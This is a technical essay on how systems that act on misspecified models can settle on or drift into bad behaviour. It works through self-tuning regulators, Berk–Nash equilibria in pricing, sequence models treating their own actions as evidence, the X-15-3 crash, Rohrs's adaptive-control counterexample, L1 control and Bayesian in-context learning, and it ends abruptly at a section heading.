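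### A biased estimate that gives the best controller

A false parameter doesn't always cause a bad decision. The best-known example in control engineering is the self-tuning regulator, which Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, analysed. A later paper, Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, works through the simplest case, a system that follows

y(t+1) + a y(t) = b u(t) + e(t+1) + c e(t)

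Here y is the output, u is the control, and the e's are independent random shocks. The number c, whose absolute value is less than one, correlates the noise in successive steps. The goal is to minimize the variance of y, and the best control is u(t) = ((a − c)/b) y(t). It removes the predictable part of the output and leaves y(t) = e(t).

The regulator knows none of these numbers. At every step it does two things:

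1. It uses least squares to fit one number, α, in the model y(t+1) + α y(t) = u(t) + error.
2. It applies u(t) = α y(t), which would bring the expected next output to zero if the model were right.

This model assumes that b is 1 and that the noise is uncorrelated, and both assumptions may be false. Suppose a = −0.9, b = 1, c = 0.5 and the shocks have variance 1. A designer who knew a exactly but assumed uncorrelated noise would set u = −0.9y and get an output variance of 1.25. A designer who instead fitted the regulator's model to a long record taken with the control switched off would estimate α as −0.94 and get a variance of 1.21. If the regulator adapts in operation and converges, its estimate is −1.4. This is a badly biased estimate of a, but it gives the best possible control, with an output variance of exactly 1.

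The explanation takes only a few lines. Least squares chooses α so that

Σ y(k+1) y(k) + α Σ y(k)² = Σ u(k) y(k)

Once α has settled, u(k) equals α y(k), and the last two terms cancel. The average of y(k+1) y(k) must therefore be zero, so successive outputs are uncorrelated. In the true system that happens only if a − αb equals c or 1/c, and 1/c would make the loop unstable. So if the estimate converges to a value that keeps the loop stable, α must be (a − c)/b, which is the best control. The bias in the estimate exactly compensates for the wrong noise model.

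Åström and Wittenmark proved the corresponding result for linear systems of any order, and they call it somewhat surprising, given the bias. The theorem requires that the system's parameters be constant, that the order of the regulator's model be compatible with the system's, and that the estimates converge. Åström reports that his colleague Ljung constructed both proofs of convergence and examples in which the estimates never converge. A separate proof that the loop stays stable requires a known delay between control and effect, a known leading coefficient for the control, and a minimum-phase system, roughly one whose dynamics a controller can cancel without ever-growing control signals.

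Whether the data can reveal the error also depends on the objective. Least squares happens to remove the same correlation that a minimum-variance controller removes. When the objective also penalizes control effort, as in the example where the controller did nothing, the two no longer match, and data that agree with the model no longer imply good control.

By 1975 self-tuning regulators were running paper machines and an ore crusher, and one had steered a supertanker for more than a year. Their designers still fixed the number of parameters, the sampling rate and the rate at which old data was discounted. According to Åström, people most often misused self-tuners by applying them to control designs that would have failed even with the right parameters.

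### When acting on a wrong model produces data that fit it

Economists have a name for a state in which an agent acts on a wrong model and sees no reason to revise it. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, define it for any number of agents. For a single agent, an action and a belief form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if

- the action is optimal given the belief, and
- the belief is the best-in-class fit, by Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the data that the action produces.

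Unlike in Berk's theorem, the best fit here depends on what the agent does, as Esponda and Pouzo stress.

In this example, a seller's true sales are 10 − p at price p, so revenue peaks at 25 when the price is 5. The pricing system assumes that sales are A − 3p. It can learn A, the overall level of demand, but its designers have fixed the response to price at three times the true figure. The system always charges A/6, the price that maximizes predicted revenue for its current estimate of A. It starts at the right price, updates A using only its latest sales figure, and faces negligible noise.

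| Price charged | Sales the model predicted | Actual sales | New estimate of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.00 | – | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| 3.33 | 10.00 | 6.67 | 16.67 |
| 2.78 | 8.33 | 7.22 | 15.56 |
| 2.59 | 7.78 | 7.41 | 15.19 |
| 2.50 (limit) | 7.50 | 7.50 | 15.00 |

The system immediately moves away from the best price. Each time sales fall short of its prediction, it lowers its estimate of demand and cuts the price again. At 2.50 its predictions are perfect and its revenue is 18.75, a quarter below what it earned at the start. Sales records at that price cannot reveal the mistake. Charging 5 for a day would reveal it, because the model predicts no sales at that price and the shop would sell five. But adjusting A still could not fix the model, because no value of A gives the right response to price. Someone would have to make the slope adjustable too.

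This is worse than the case of the controller that did nothing. Esponda and Pouzo separate the two cases in a review ten years later, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026). An agent with a correct model can hold false beliefs about actions it never takes, because those actions never generate data. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. If an agent's model class excludes the truth, a false theory may be its best explanation even for the results of actions it does take. Trying new actions can correct the first agent's beliefs, but the second agent also needs a better model.

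The economist Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that an agent with a wrong model can cycle between actions forever, and *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* lists his paper among the early work on the subject. To see how this can happen, consider a second seller that can charge only 1 or 3 and considers two hypotheses about its customers, both false.

| | Sales at price 1 | Sales at price 3 | Price with more revenue |
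| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Customers barely react to price | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Customers react strongly to price | 8 | 2 | 1 |

While the seller charges 1, it sells 12, as the "barely react" hypothesis predicts. The seller grows more confident in that hypothesis until a price of 3 looks better. At 3 it sells only 2, as the "react strongly" hypothesis predicts, so the seller soon returns to 1 and the cycle repeats.

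If the noise in sales is bell-shaped, a period at price 3 shifts the odds four times as far as a period at price 1, because the losing hypothesis's prediction is off by 8 instead of 4. The seller therefore spends about 80% of its time at price 1 and earns 10.8 on average, though it could earn 12 by always charging 1. With that mixture of prices the two hypotheses fit equally well, so the long-run pattern is a Berk–Nash equilibrium with a mixed action. The coin learner of the previous section also swung between two false hypotheses, but that tie was built into the problem, while this one results from the seller's behaviour.

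The cycling seller could notice its error, because its favoured hypothesis predicts badly after every price change and a routine check of prediction errors would flag that. The seller that settled at 2.50 would pass the same check. Esponda and Pouzo note in their review that the theory takes agents' models as given, so the agents never consider that their model might be wrong, but a deployed system can include such a check.

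### Sequence models that take their own actions as evidence

A large neural network has a far richer model class than these sellers, but that does not remove every such trap. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a record. When such a model acts by choosing what it predicts an expert would do next, it can wrongly treat its own choice as evidence.

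Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. In the training records, an expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model is trained on the expert's choices and the results, but not on what the expert knew. It correctly learns that every box opened in these records contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the right probability is one half.

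Write θ for the hidden fact, here the location of the prize, a for the action and o for what the model then observes. Ordinary conditioning gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that an expert who knew θ would take action a. It belongs in the formula when an expert acted. When the model itself acted without knowing θ, the action carries no information about θ, and the factor must go:

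P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, set from outside the process that produced the records. The model may then learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them.

Ortega and colleagues also tried a game with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide by three the odds that machine 3, rather than any one of the others, is the best. But a model that treats its own play as an expert's also multiplies those odds by six, since an expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other. A losing play therefore doubles the odds in favour of the losing machine. In one run of 20 plays, such a model chose the same bad machine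 19 times and won five times. Two of its three runs ended on a wrong machine, while in all three runs with the corrected formula, the model was mostly playing the best one by the end.

With a language model, the hidden fact is whatever the human writers knew that the model lacks. If the model treats its own guess as evidence from an informed writer, it becomes more confident without any new information. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it to tacos. They add that if a model's output enters the data for later training, retraining on that data will only confirm its biases.

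To correct the error, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model's actions with a procedure they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's next action, draws its own action from that prediction, and continues from there. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what the right action would have been, and training penalises the model more the less probability it gave that action. The model learns to predict observations in the usual way. They show that a sufficiently flexible model trained like this learns the corrected formula. The procedure needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. A fixed collection of demonstrations is not enough in general, even if it contains every possible sequence, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues described learning from such a collection as an open problem.

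The effect is small if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact, and there is no effect if nothing is hidden. The experimental evidence is six short runs of a toy game, though the formulas explain the result well. The argument also concerns models that learn only by predicting records. A model like Composer, which trains on users' reactions to its own edits, gets a corrective signal that a pure predictor lacks, so the toy game is a poor guide to the size of the effect in such models.

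### What exploration costs

In most of these examples, a deliberate change of behaviour would have exposed the error. The control theorist Feldbaum argued around 1960 that the best control of an uncertain system must combine probing, which improves the estimates, with caution, which keeps the system safe. He called this dual control. Computing the exact balance is rarely practical. Åström wrote in 1975 that it required excessive computation, and his self-tuning regulators do not probe deliberately.

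A system can learn its parameters with less disturbance if it has more time to probe. In the system with a = 1 and b = 0.5, running at K = 1 with noise of variance 1, adding a random test signal to the control gives an estimate of b with standard error 1/(s√n), where s is the standard deviation of the signal and n is the number of steps. For a standard error of 0.1, a signal with s = 0.1 needs 10,000 steps and raises the variance of x by 0.25%. A signal with s = 1 needs only 100 steps but raises the variance by 25%.

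In *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues write that safe flight depends mainly on what the controller does in the first two or three seconds after a failure, which is at most 300 steps at 100 control steps a second. Strong test signals can make the aircraft behave in undesirable ways, make motion about one axis disturb another, and provoke a harmful interaction between the pilot and the aircraft. They can also shake the structure at frequencies that the controller's model leaves out, so a signal meant to correct one wrong assumption can cause trouble because of another. A damaged aircraft most needs correct parameters, but test signals may make its condition worse. Xargay and colleagues conclude that for reliable flight control, persistent excitation seems to be "a no–go decision".

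Xargay and colleagues are promoting a rival method, L1 adaptive control. It very quickly estimates the combined effect of the model's errors and compensates through a filter that keeps abrupt signals from reaching the controls. It aims for good control and does not need the true parameters. In a simulator, pilots flew a model of a small test aircraft while the researchers reduced its natural pitch stability to zero. The aircraft became almost unflyable with the existing controller but remained predictable with the L1 controller, with some oscillation. The pilots flew each task without practice or repetition, and Xargay and colleagues call the results preliminary. Still, the results suggest that a system that only has to keep flying may not need to identify its parameters.

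There are compromises between constant probing and none. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe work in which the excitation shrinks over time, so the system explores mostly at the start. A team can also explore where mistakes do little harm, for instance by charging a different price for one day in one shop.

The choice of test matters as much as its size. Switching the controller off separates the three systems in the table most clearly, with coefficients of 1, 2 and 0.5, but deviations in the system with a = 2 would double at every step. Raising the gain to 1.5 separates the systems less clearly but keeps all three stable. The data at K = 1 fix only a − b, so they also allow many other pairs of a and b. The test at K = 1.5 is safe for those with b between −1 and 3, but the data don't show that b lies in that range, so the engineer has to know this from another source before running the test.

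## Keeping the system stable while it adapts

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, so its update rule is part of the feedback loop. Even with informative data, the updates can destabilize a system that a fixed controller would have kept stable.

### The loss of the third X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) describes how the controller set its gains, the numbers by which it multiplied errors in the aircraft's rotation to get control commands. High gains made the aircraft respond well, but gains above some limit, which changed with speed and altitude, made it oscillate. The MH-96 searched for that limit continuously. It filtered its own output to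 pick out oscillations near 0.5 Hz, then raised the gain when they were smaller than a threshold and lowered it when they were larger. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains.

On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight and the pilot died. Dydek and colleagues give the sequence of events, much of which comes from the radio transcript:

1. At about 26 km, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control, and the pilot switched to backup systems.
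2. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was excessive, and the aircraft's heading began to drift.
3. At the peak altitude of about 81 km the aircraft pointed 15° to the right of its path. The drift then continued, and the aircraft entered a spin at Mach 5.
4. At about 36 km the pilot recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was now in an inverted dive.
5. The MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which prevented any further recovery.
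6. The loads reached 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and the aircraft broke apart at about 20 km.

The transcript therefore links the adaptive controller most directly to the fifth event. After the disturbance, the excessive manoeuvre and the spin, the controller took away the pilot's last chance to recover.

Dydek and colleagues suggest that the MH-96 controller also played a part earlier in the accident. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and assumed that the disturbance had cut the effectiveness of one control surface by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, paused near 15°, left its path, spun and went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Because the 80% loss is an assumption, the simulation shows one way the accident could have happened. In a later article, *Adaptive Control and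 the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they write only that the interplay of controller and aircraft might have led to the crash.

With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed its flight despite the same failure. But this controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion, allowed for the limits of the control surfaces, and had a well-designed fixed controller underneath. Its designers had built it for exactly this kind of failure. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better adaptation, and it doesn't support their claim that a modern controller would have flown all 200 missions safely.

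### Model-reference adaptive control

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. In the 1970s, control theorists developed adaptive controllers that did, and the best-known design is model-reference adaptive control. Suppose that an engineer has to control a system, which engineers call the plant, and believes that it obeys

dy/dt = −y + 2u

where y is the output and u is the control. The engineer trusts the form of this equation but not the numbers −1 and 2. The controller then has four parts.

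1. A reference model describes how the output should respond to a command r. Here it is dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r, so the output should approach a new command with a time constant of a third of a second.
2. The control law is u = k_r r + k_y y, with two adjustable gains.
3. The error is e = y − y_m, the actual output minus the desired one.
4. The update changes each gain in proportion to the error times the signal that the gain multiplies: dk_r/dt = −γer and dk_y/dt = −γey, where γ sets the speed of adaptation.

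If the output is too high while the command is positive, k_r is probably too large, and the update rule lowers it. With the assumed numbers, the ideal gains are k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, because they make the plant's equation identical to the reference model's.

The stability proof follows a single quantity. Write p and q for the differences between k_r and k_y and their ideal values. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

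de/dt = −3e + 2(pr + qy)

The function V = e²/2 + (p² + q²)/γ combines the tracking error and the errors in the gains. In its rate of change, the term 2e(pr + qy) from e²/2 cancels the term −2e(pr + qy) from the update rule, which leaves dV/dt = −3e². V cannot grow, so the error and the gains stay bounded. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) completes the proof for a plant of this kind by showing that e tends to zero. The gains need not approach their ideal values, because that also requires excitation.

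The cancellation works because the gain errors act on e directly, through a first-order equation. The general proofs of around 1980 secured the same property with assumptions about the plant. Control engineers write an equation like the one above as a transfer function, 2/(s+1), in which s stands for differentiation. The roots of the denominator are the plant's poles, and the roots of the numerator are its zeros. The proofs assume that the designer knows

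- the relative degree, which is the number of poles minus the number of zeros,
- an upper limit on the number of poles,
- the sign of the control's effect, and
- that the plant is minimum-phase.

The relative degree is the most troublesome item. It determines how far the output can lag behind a fast control signal, roughly 90° per unit of relative degree. Real plants have small delays, flexible parts and slow actuators that add lag at high frequencies, and nobody knows all of them. For controllers that work in discrete steps, the corresponding assumption is that the plant's delay is a known whole number of steps.

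### Rohrs's counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. They used the controller just described, but the true plant was

2/(s+1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor, the unmodelled dynamics, is heavily damped and has little effect at 1 radian per second, where it reduces a signal by less than 1% and delays it by 7.5°. But it raises the plant's relative degree from one to three, and at 16.1 rad/s the whole plant lags by 180°, so it responds to a sine wave with an inverted one.

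Under the assumed equation, the plant is stable for any negative k_y, and a more negative k_y only makes it respond faster. The true plant, however, becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17. Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, which give a stable loop that responds much like the reference model. Any instability would therefore come from the adaptation.

In one set of simulations, a small persistent disturbance made the gains drift. For example, when the command is zero, the desired output is also zero, so the error equals the measured output. The update for k_y is then −γ times the square of that output, which is never positive. Under a constant disturbance, the output settled at a nonzero value and looked steady for a long time, while k_y kept falling until the system became unstable.

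The same thing happened with a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t on the output. With γ = 1, and averaged over each cycle, k_y falls at a rate equal to half the mean square of the oscillation in the measured output. k_r rises at the same rate, which keeps the average output near 2. By this calculation, k_y falls from −0.65 to −17 in about ten minutes. This agrees well with the simulation by Rohrs and colleagues, whose plot covers a little over nine minutes and ends as the instability sets in. A disturbance half as large would take about four times as long. In these simulations a smaller disturbance only delayed the instability, and Rohrs and colleagues found the drift at every disturbance frequency they tried.

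A fast command, 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, caused a different failure without any disturbance. At that frequency the plant inverts the sine wave, so its output is too low when the command is high. The update therefore raises k_r. This enlarges the inverted response and increases the error, so the update raises k_r further. The signals grew violently within the 20-second simulation, while the gains were still well inside the range in which fixed gains would be stable.

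With a command of 0.3 + 2 sin 8t, the system stayed stable, although the sine wave was slightly larger. The reason lies in the gains at which the true plant would match the reference model exactly at a single frequency, ignoring the small constant. At 8 rad/s, these gains are k_r = 1.28 and k_y = −5.1, which is safely inside the limit of −17, so the updates can settle there. At 16.1 rad/s, k_r is practically zero and k_y is −17, right at the limit, so the updates have no safe gains to settle at.

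Rohrs and colleagues traced both failures to a feature shared by the adaptive algorithms they studied. The update multiplies the error by a signal and adds up the result over time. If the error contains the term a sin(ωt + φ) and the signal contains c sin ωt, their product averages ½ac cos φ, so the adapted gain changes by that amount per second indefinitely. They proved that this operation has infinite gain, meaning that no fixed multiple of its input limits its output. This does no harm under the assumptions of the stability proofs, but those proofs no longer apply when the relative degree is wrong.

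In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence, because instability could result "with high probability". In the 1985 version, they limit this conclusion to the algorithms as published and ask how the adaptive systems already in use differ from them. The narrower conclusion is fairer, because the proof of infinite gain is rigorous, but the step from there to instability is partly heuristic, as they say, and rests on simulations.

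### How control theorists replied

In a comment printed with Rohrs and colleagues' paper, Åström attributes the drift to poor excitation. A constant command of 2 fixes only one relation between the two gains, k_r = 0.5 − k_y, because every pair on that line gives the right steady output. A disturbance can then push the gains along the line until they reach the unstable region. A sinusoidal command determines both gains, and unmodelled dynamics cause no trouble if the sine wave is slow enough and large enough to outweigh the disturbances. Åström applies the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data" and suggests adding such a signal or switching the adaptation off when the command doesn't supply one.

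The frequency of the command matters. The 16.1 rad/s command excites both gains but makes the system unstable. Rohrs and colleagues accept that enough low-frequency excitation can help, but they warn that the system may then tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews this counterexample along with other unexpected instabilities. One of his explanations is that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change the adaptive algorithm suggests may itself introduce instability. The counterexample fits this explanation well. With k_y at −0.65, the first-order equation predicts that deviations die out at a rate of 2.3 per second, and the true plant's slowest rate is 3.0. With k_y at −17, the equation predicts a rate of 35 per second, but the true plant oscillates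 without settling. The model was adequate at first, but the controller's updates moved the gains to values where the model was useless.

### Repairs to the update rule

Most repairs change the update so that it cannot accumulate small errors forever. In the table, k is a gain, w is the signal it multiplies, and the other symbols are positive constants the designer chooses.

| Repair | Update rule | What it secures | What it gives up |
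| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dead zone | −γew if \|e\| > d, otherwise 0 | No drift from disturbances that keep the error below d | Accuracy finer than d |
| Leakage (σ-modification) | −γew − σk | Gains that stay bounded under bounded disturbances | Zero error, and gains it has already learned |
| Error-scaled leakage (e-modification) | −γew − ν\|e\|k | The same, with less leakage when the error is small | Accuracy while errors persist |
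| Projection | −γew, but stop at preset limits on k | Gains inside a chosen range | Any better gain outside that range |
| Normalisation | −γew/(1 + w²) | A limit on how much large signals speed up the updates | Speed; it does not stop drift by itself |
| Slower adaptation | −γew with a smaller γ | Updates too slow to interact with the plant's own motion | Quick recovery; drift only takes longer |

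These guarantees also have conditions. The dead zone needs a known bound on the disturbance, and the proofs for the leakage rules hold only if the unmodelled dynamics are limited. Some other ideas fail outright. For example, Rohrs and colleagues report that filtering the error only lowers the frequency at which a command destabilises the system.

Leakage limits the ten-minute drift, but it can also slow the plant's response. With σ = 0.075 and γ = 1, the same averaging calculation has k_y settle near −0.8 instead of falling to −17, and the average output is about 1.95 instead of 2. If the disturbance then stops and the command stays at 2, leakage pulls both gains towards the smallest pair that still gives the right steady output, k_r = 0.25 and k_y = 0.25. The output still looks nearly perfect, but at the next change of command the plant will respond with a time constant of about two seconds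 instead of a third of a second, because the controller has lost the gains that made it fast.

Projection avoids that loss, but the designer has to choose the limits. If the designer allows k_y to range from −5 to 0, the drift stops at −5 and the system stays stable. If the designer trusts the first-order equation and allows values down to −30, projection gives no protection. Choosing a safe limit therefore requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out.

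### Fast estimates behind a filter

Slower adaptation is a drawback for a damaged aircraft, which needs correction within seconds. Hovakimyan and colleagues explain the trade-off with a plant so simple that the adaptive controller reduces to an ordinary integrator with gain Γ, the adaptation speed. Their formulas let the reader calculate how much delay the loop can have before the controller becomes unstable.

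| Adaptation speed Γ | Phase margin | Tolerated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18° | 0.10 s |
| 100 | 5.7° | 0.010 s |
| 1,000 | 1.8° | 0.001 s |

The phase margin is the extra lag that would make the loop unstable. When the system adapts ten times faster, the loop tolerates only about a tenth as much delay, so an unmodelled delay of a fiftieth of a second makes it unstable at all but the lowest of the three adaptation speeds.

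L1 adaptive control, the method that Xargay and colleagues promoted for aircraft in place of test signals, removes this trade-off by separating the estimate from the control. It has three parts:

1. A predictor runs alongside the plant, receives the same control signal, and computes the output it expects.
2. A fast update adjusts an estimate of the combined uncertainty until the prediction matches the measurement.
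3. The controller subtracts this estimate from the command, but only after a low-pass filter has removed its fast components.

For a plant dx/dt = −ax + b(u + θx), where θ is unknown but has magnitude at most θ_max, Hovakimyan and colleagues prove that the prediction error never exceeds 2θ_max/√Γ, where Γ is the adaptation speed. Increasing Γ a hundredfold cuts this bound to a tenth. The system also stays close to a reference system, which is how the same filtered controller would perform if θ were known. In the simple example, the phase margin approaches 90° as Γ grows, instead of falling to zero.

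The proof requires the filter's bandwidth to be high enough for the size of the uncertainty. For this plant and a first-order filter, a bandwidth above 2bθ_max is sufficient. But a higher bandwidth reduces the delay the system can tolerate, so if the uncertainty and the unmodelled delay are both large, there may be no acceptable bandwidth. The controller also leaves fast errors uncorrected, because it compensates only for what passes through the filter.

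How much such a system learns is debatable. Hovakimyan and colleagues note that its reference system has the same structure as a disturbance observer, an established design that estimates and cancels the mismatch between a plant and its model. Cancelling the mismatch is similar to correcting the output without changing the model, except that the correction keeps changing with conditions.

### The counterexample in flight

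Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010) rebuilt the counterexample with a small unmanned aircraft in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*. One of them, Valavani, had worked on the original paper. A commercial autopilot flew the aircraft, and an adaptive controller modified the turn-rate command sent to the autopilot. Software added artificial dynamics to the measured turn rate so that the whole system lagged by 180° at 1.6 rad/s.

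Xargay and colleagues first connected the flight hardware to a simulated aircraft. Standard model-reference control followed slow commands well. When the commands varied at 1 rad/s, the controller suddenly produced a burst of huge commands of its own, up to 100 degrees per second in either direction, and then recovered. At 1.6 rad/s, its gains drifted and the system became unstable. The autopilot's built-in command limits kept the full effect of such episodes from reaching the aircraft, and the team writes that without them the aircraft would probably have been lost.

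The flights gave similar results at 1.6 rad/s. The standard controller's gains drifted and its commands again passed 100 degrees per second. When the team made adaptation 1.5 times faster, the gains drifted slowly at first and then diverged rapidly. They also diverged slowly in a flight without artificial dynamics. Error-scaled leakage kept the system stable, but the aircraft no longer followed even the constant part of the command. The L1 controller stayed stable and followed the constant part but not the sine wave, as the theory predicts for a filter with a bandwidth of 0.6 rad/s. In a final flight, the team let the standard controller go unstable and then switched to the L1 controller, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds.

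Another test, again with a simulated aircraft, locked the left aileron at −6° and later freed it.

| Controller | Recovery after the aileron locked | Recovery after it was freed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot alone | about 20 s | not reported |
| Standard model-reference control | about 20 s | none; became unstable |
| With error-scaled leakage | about 35 s | about 50 s |
| L1 control | about 15 s | about 15 s |

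The standard controller coped with the failure, but its gains began to drift and it became unstable when the repair returned the aircraft to its original state. A test that stops once the system has adapted to a fault would miss this. The autopilot without adaptation also recovered almost its full performance, so in this case adaptation gained about five seconds at best.

The tests confirm that the counterexample also occurs outside simulation. They are weaker evidence for ranking the repairs, because the developers of L1 control ran them. The developers did tune the two main controllers to tolerate about the same delay, 0.15 seconds, and they concede that further tuning might improve the leakage results. The L1 controller also produced small oscillations for about three seconds in flight, because the preset limits on its estimate were too tight for the turbulence.

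### Larger systems and neural networks

The counterexample has one input, one output and two adjustable gains. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Ghai, Chen, Hazan and Megretski, 2022) examines how much misspecification a controller can tolerate as systems get larger. The true system is nonlinear and unknown, and the controller approximates it with a linear model. Tolerance is the largest deviation from that model at which disturbances still have a bounded effect. The small-gain theorem, the standard way to guarantee stability, can only certify a tolerance that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. An older method achieves a much higher tolerance, but its computing time can grow exponentially.

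Ghai and colleagues give an efficient controller whose error tolerance shrinks only polynomially with the number of dimensions. Doubling the dimensions divides the tolerated error by some factor, whereas under exponential shrinkage each added dimension would do that. The tolerance also doesn't depend on how uncertain the linear model's parameters are. Their result covers fully actuated systems, where the controls can push every state variable independently. This excludes quadrotors, which have to tilt before they can move sideways.

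A neural network in the controller can reduce the structural error, but the drift can still occur. Suppose the controller represents an unknown force as a weighted sum of features that a network learned in training, and updates each weight in proportion to the error times its feature. Any part of the force that the features cannot represent then acts on the update like a persistent disturbance. Adding features makes that part smaller, but it also adds weights that the data may not determine, and those weights can drift.

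The choice of what to adapt therefore affects stability as well as accuracy. A designer can easily set projection limits for the mass that Nguyen's quadrotor controller estimates, because that mass cannot be less than the empty drone's. The 100 numbers that Altawaitan and Atanasov's controller adjusts can represent many more changes but have no such natural limits. Their payload flights are evidence that the loop stays stable with one load on two paths, but they cannot rule out a slow drift like the one in the counterexample, where the output looked settled for most of the ten minutes before the system failed.

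## Adapting through context, with the weights fixed

When a network adapts through its context, only its input changes, so it has no stored gains that can drift. Once the recent data leave the input, the network behaves as it did before it received them.

The model class of such a network is the set of predictions that some context can produce. Training determines this set, and it can be much smaller than one would expect from the number of weights.

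### How a network comes to learn from examples

Researchers often study in-context learning with linear regression, because they know the right answer exactly. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, train small networks in four steps:

1. Draw a task w, which is a list of ten slopes.
2. Draw 50 inputs x, each a list of ten numbers, and compute y = w · x for each, sometimes with added noise.
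3. Show the network the pairs in order, and have it predict each y from the current x and the pairs before it.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error, then start again with a new task.

The networks are transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Each one trained on about 7.4 million sequences. Because the slopes keep changing, a network does better if its weights store a procedure for working out the slopes from the examples than if they store any one set of slopes. After training, it can use that procedure to work out slopes that weren't in its training data.

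The ordinary text that language models train on contains tasks. In a list of countries and their capitals, for instance, a model can predict the next capital more easily if it has worked out the relation. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for such an inferred relation inside Llama-3-8B. They ran the model on prompts whose examples shared a relation and on corrupted prompts whose examples did not, then copied part of the model's internal activity from an intact run into a corrupted one. Copying 68 to 73 of the activity's 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the others restored none. The model apparently represents the inferred task in a small part of its activity, although the experiment doesn't show how it computes that representation.

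### The Bayesian account

Suppose training goes perfectly, so that no other procedure would predict better on average over the training tasks. The network's prediction from a set of examples D must then be

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(task | D) × P(y | x, task)

where P(task | D) ∝ P(task) × P(D | task)

The sum runs over all the training tasks. P(task) is how often a task occurred in training, and P(D | task) is how well the task fits the examples in the context. The prediction is an average over the training tasks, weighted by their frequency and fit. This is Bayes' rule with the training mix as the prior. Nobody has to program it, because it is the best possible prediction when tasks come from that mix.

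A task that never occurred in training has a prior weight of zero, and no number of examples can raise that weight. Tang and colleagues derive the ideal Bayesian prediction for a family of tasks whose slopes all lie in a small subspace. The prediction doesn't change when an input changes only in directions outside that subspace. For example, if humidity never mattered in any training task, an ideal learner will keep ignoring humidity in a building where it matters.

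### Two training slopes and a new one

The smallest example has one slope. Suppose y = wx plus noise of variance 1, and half the training sequences used a slope of 1 and the other half a slope of 2. In deployment the slope is 1.4, and x is always 1. Each observation y changes the log-odds of slope 1 against slope 2 by

½(y − 2)² − ½(y − 1)² = 1.5 − y

The average y is 1.4, so the log-odds for slope 1 grow by 0.10 per observation on average. The table follows this expected value.

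| Observations | Expected log-odds for slope 1 | Probability of slope 1 at that value | Predicted y (truth: 1.40) | Standard error of least squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.50 | – |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 20 | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 0.07 |

After 50 observations, the ideal Bayesian learner assigns over 99% probability to the wrong slope, 1. About a quarter of individual runs favour slope 2 at that point, but longer records settle on slope 1. Least squares, which allows any slope, approaches the true value of 1.4. The Bayesian learner predicts best before it has seen any data, when its error is only 0.10. With more data, its error grows to 0.40 because the posterior concentrates on the closest of its allowed slopes, which don't include 1.4.

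The same prior helps when the true slope is one of the two. If it is 1, the log-odds for that slope grow by 0.5 per observation on average, and their expected value after ten observations corresponds to over 99% confidence in the right answer. With the same data, least squares would still typically be off by 0.3. Narrow training therefore speeds up adaptation when the true slope is within the training range but can prevent it from succeeding when the slope is outside it.

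Training on more slopes reduces the error. With slopes of 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 2.0, the learner could find 1.4 exactly, and it would be off by at most 0.05 for any other slope between 1 and 2. But given a slope of 2.6, it would still settle on 2.0.

### Language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly

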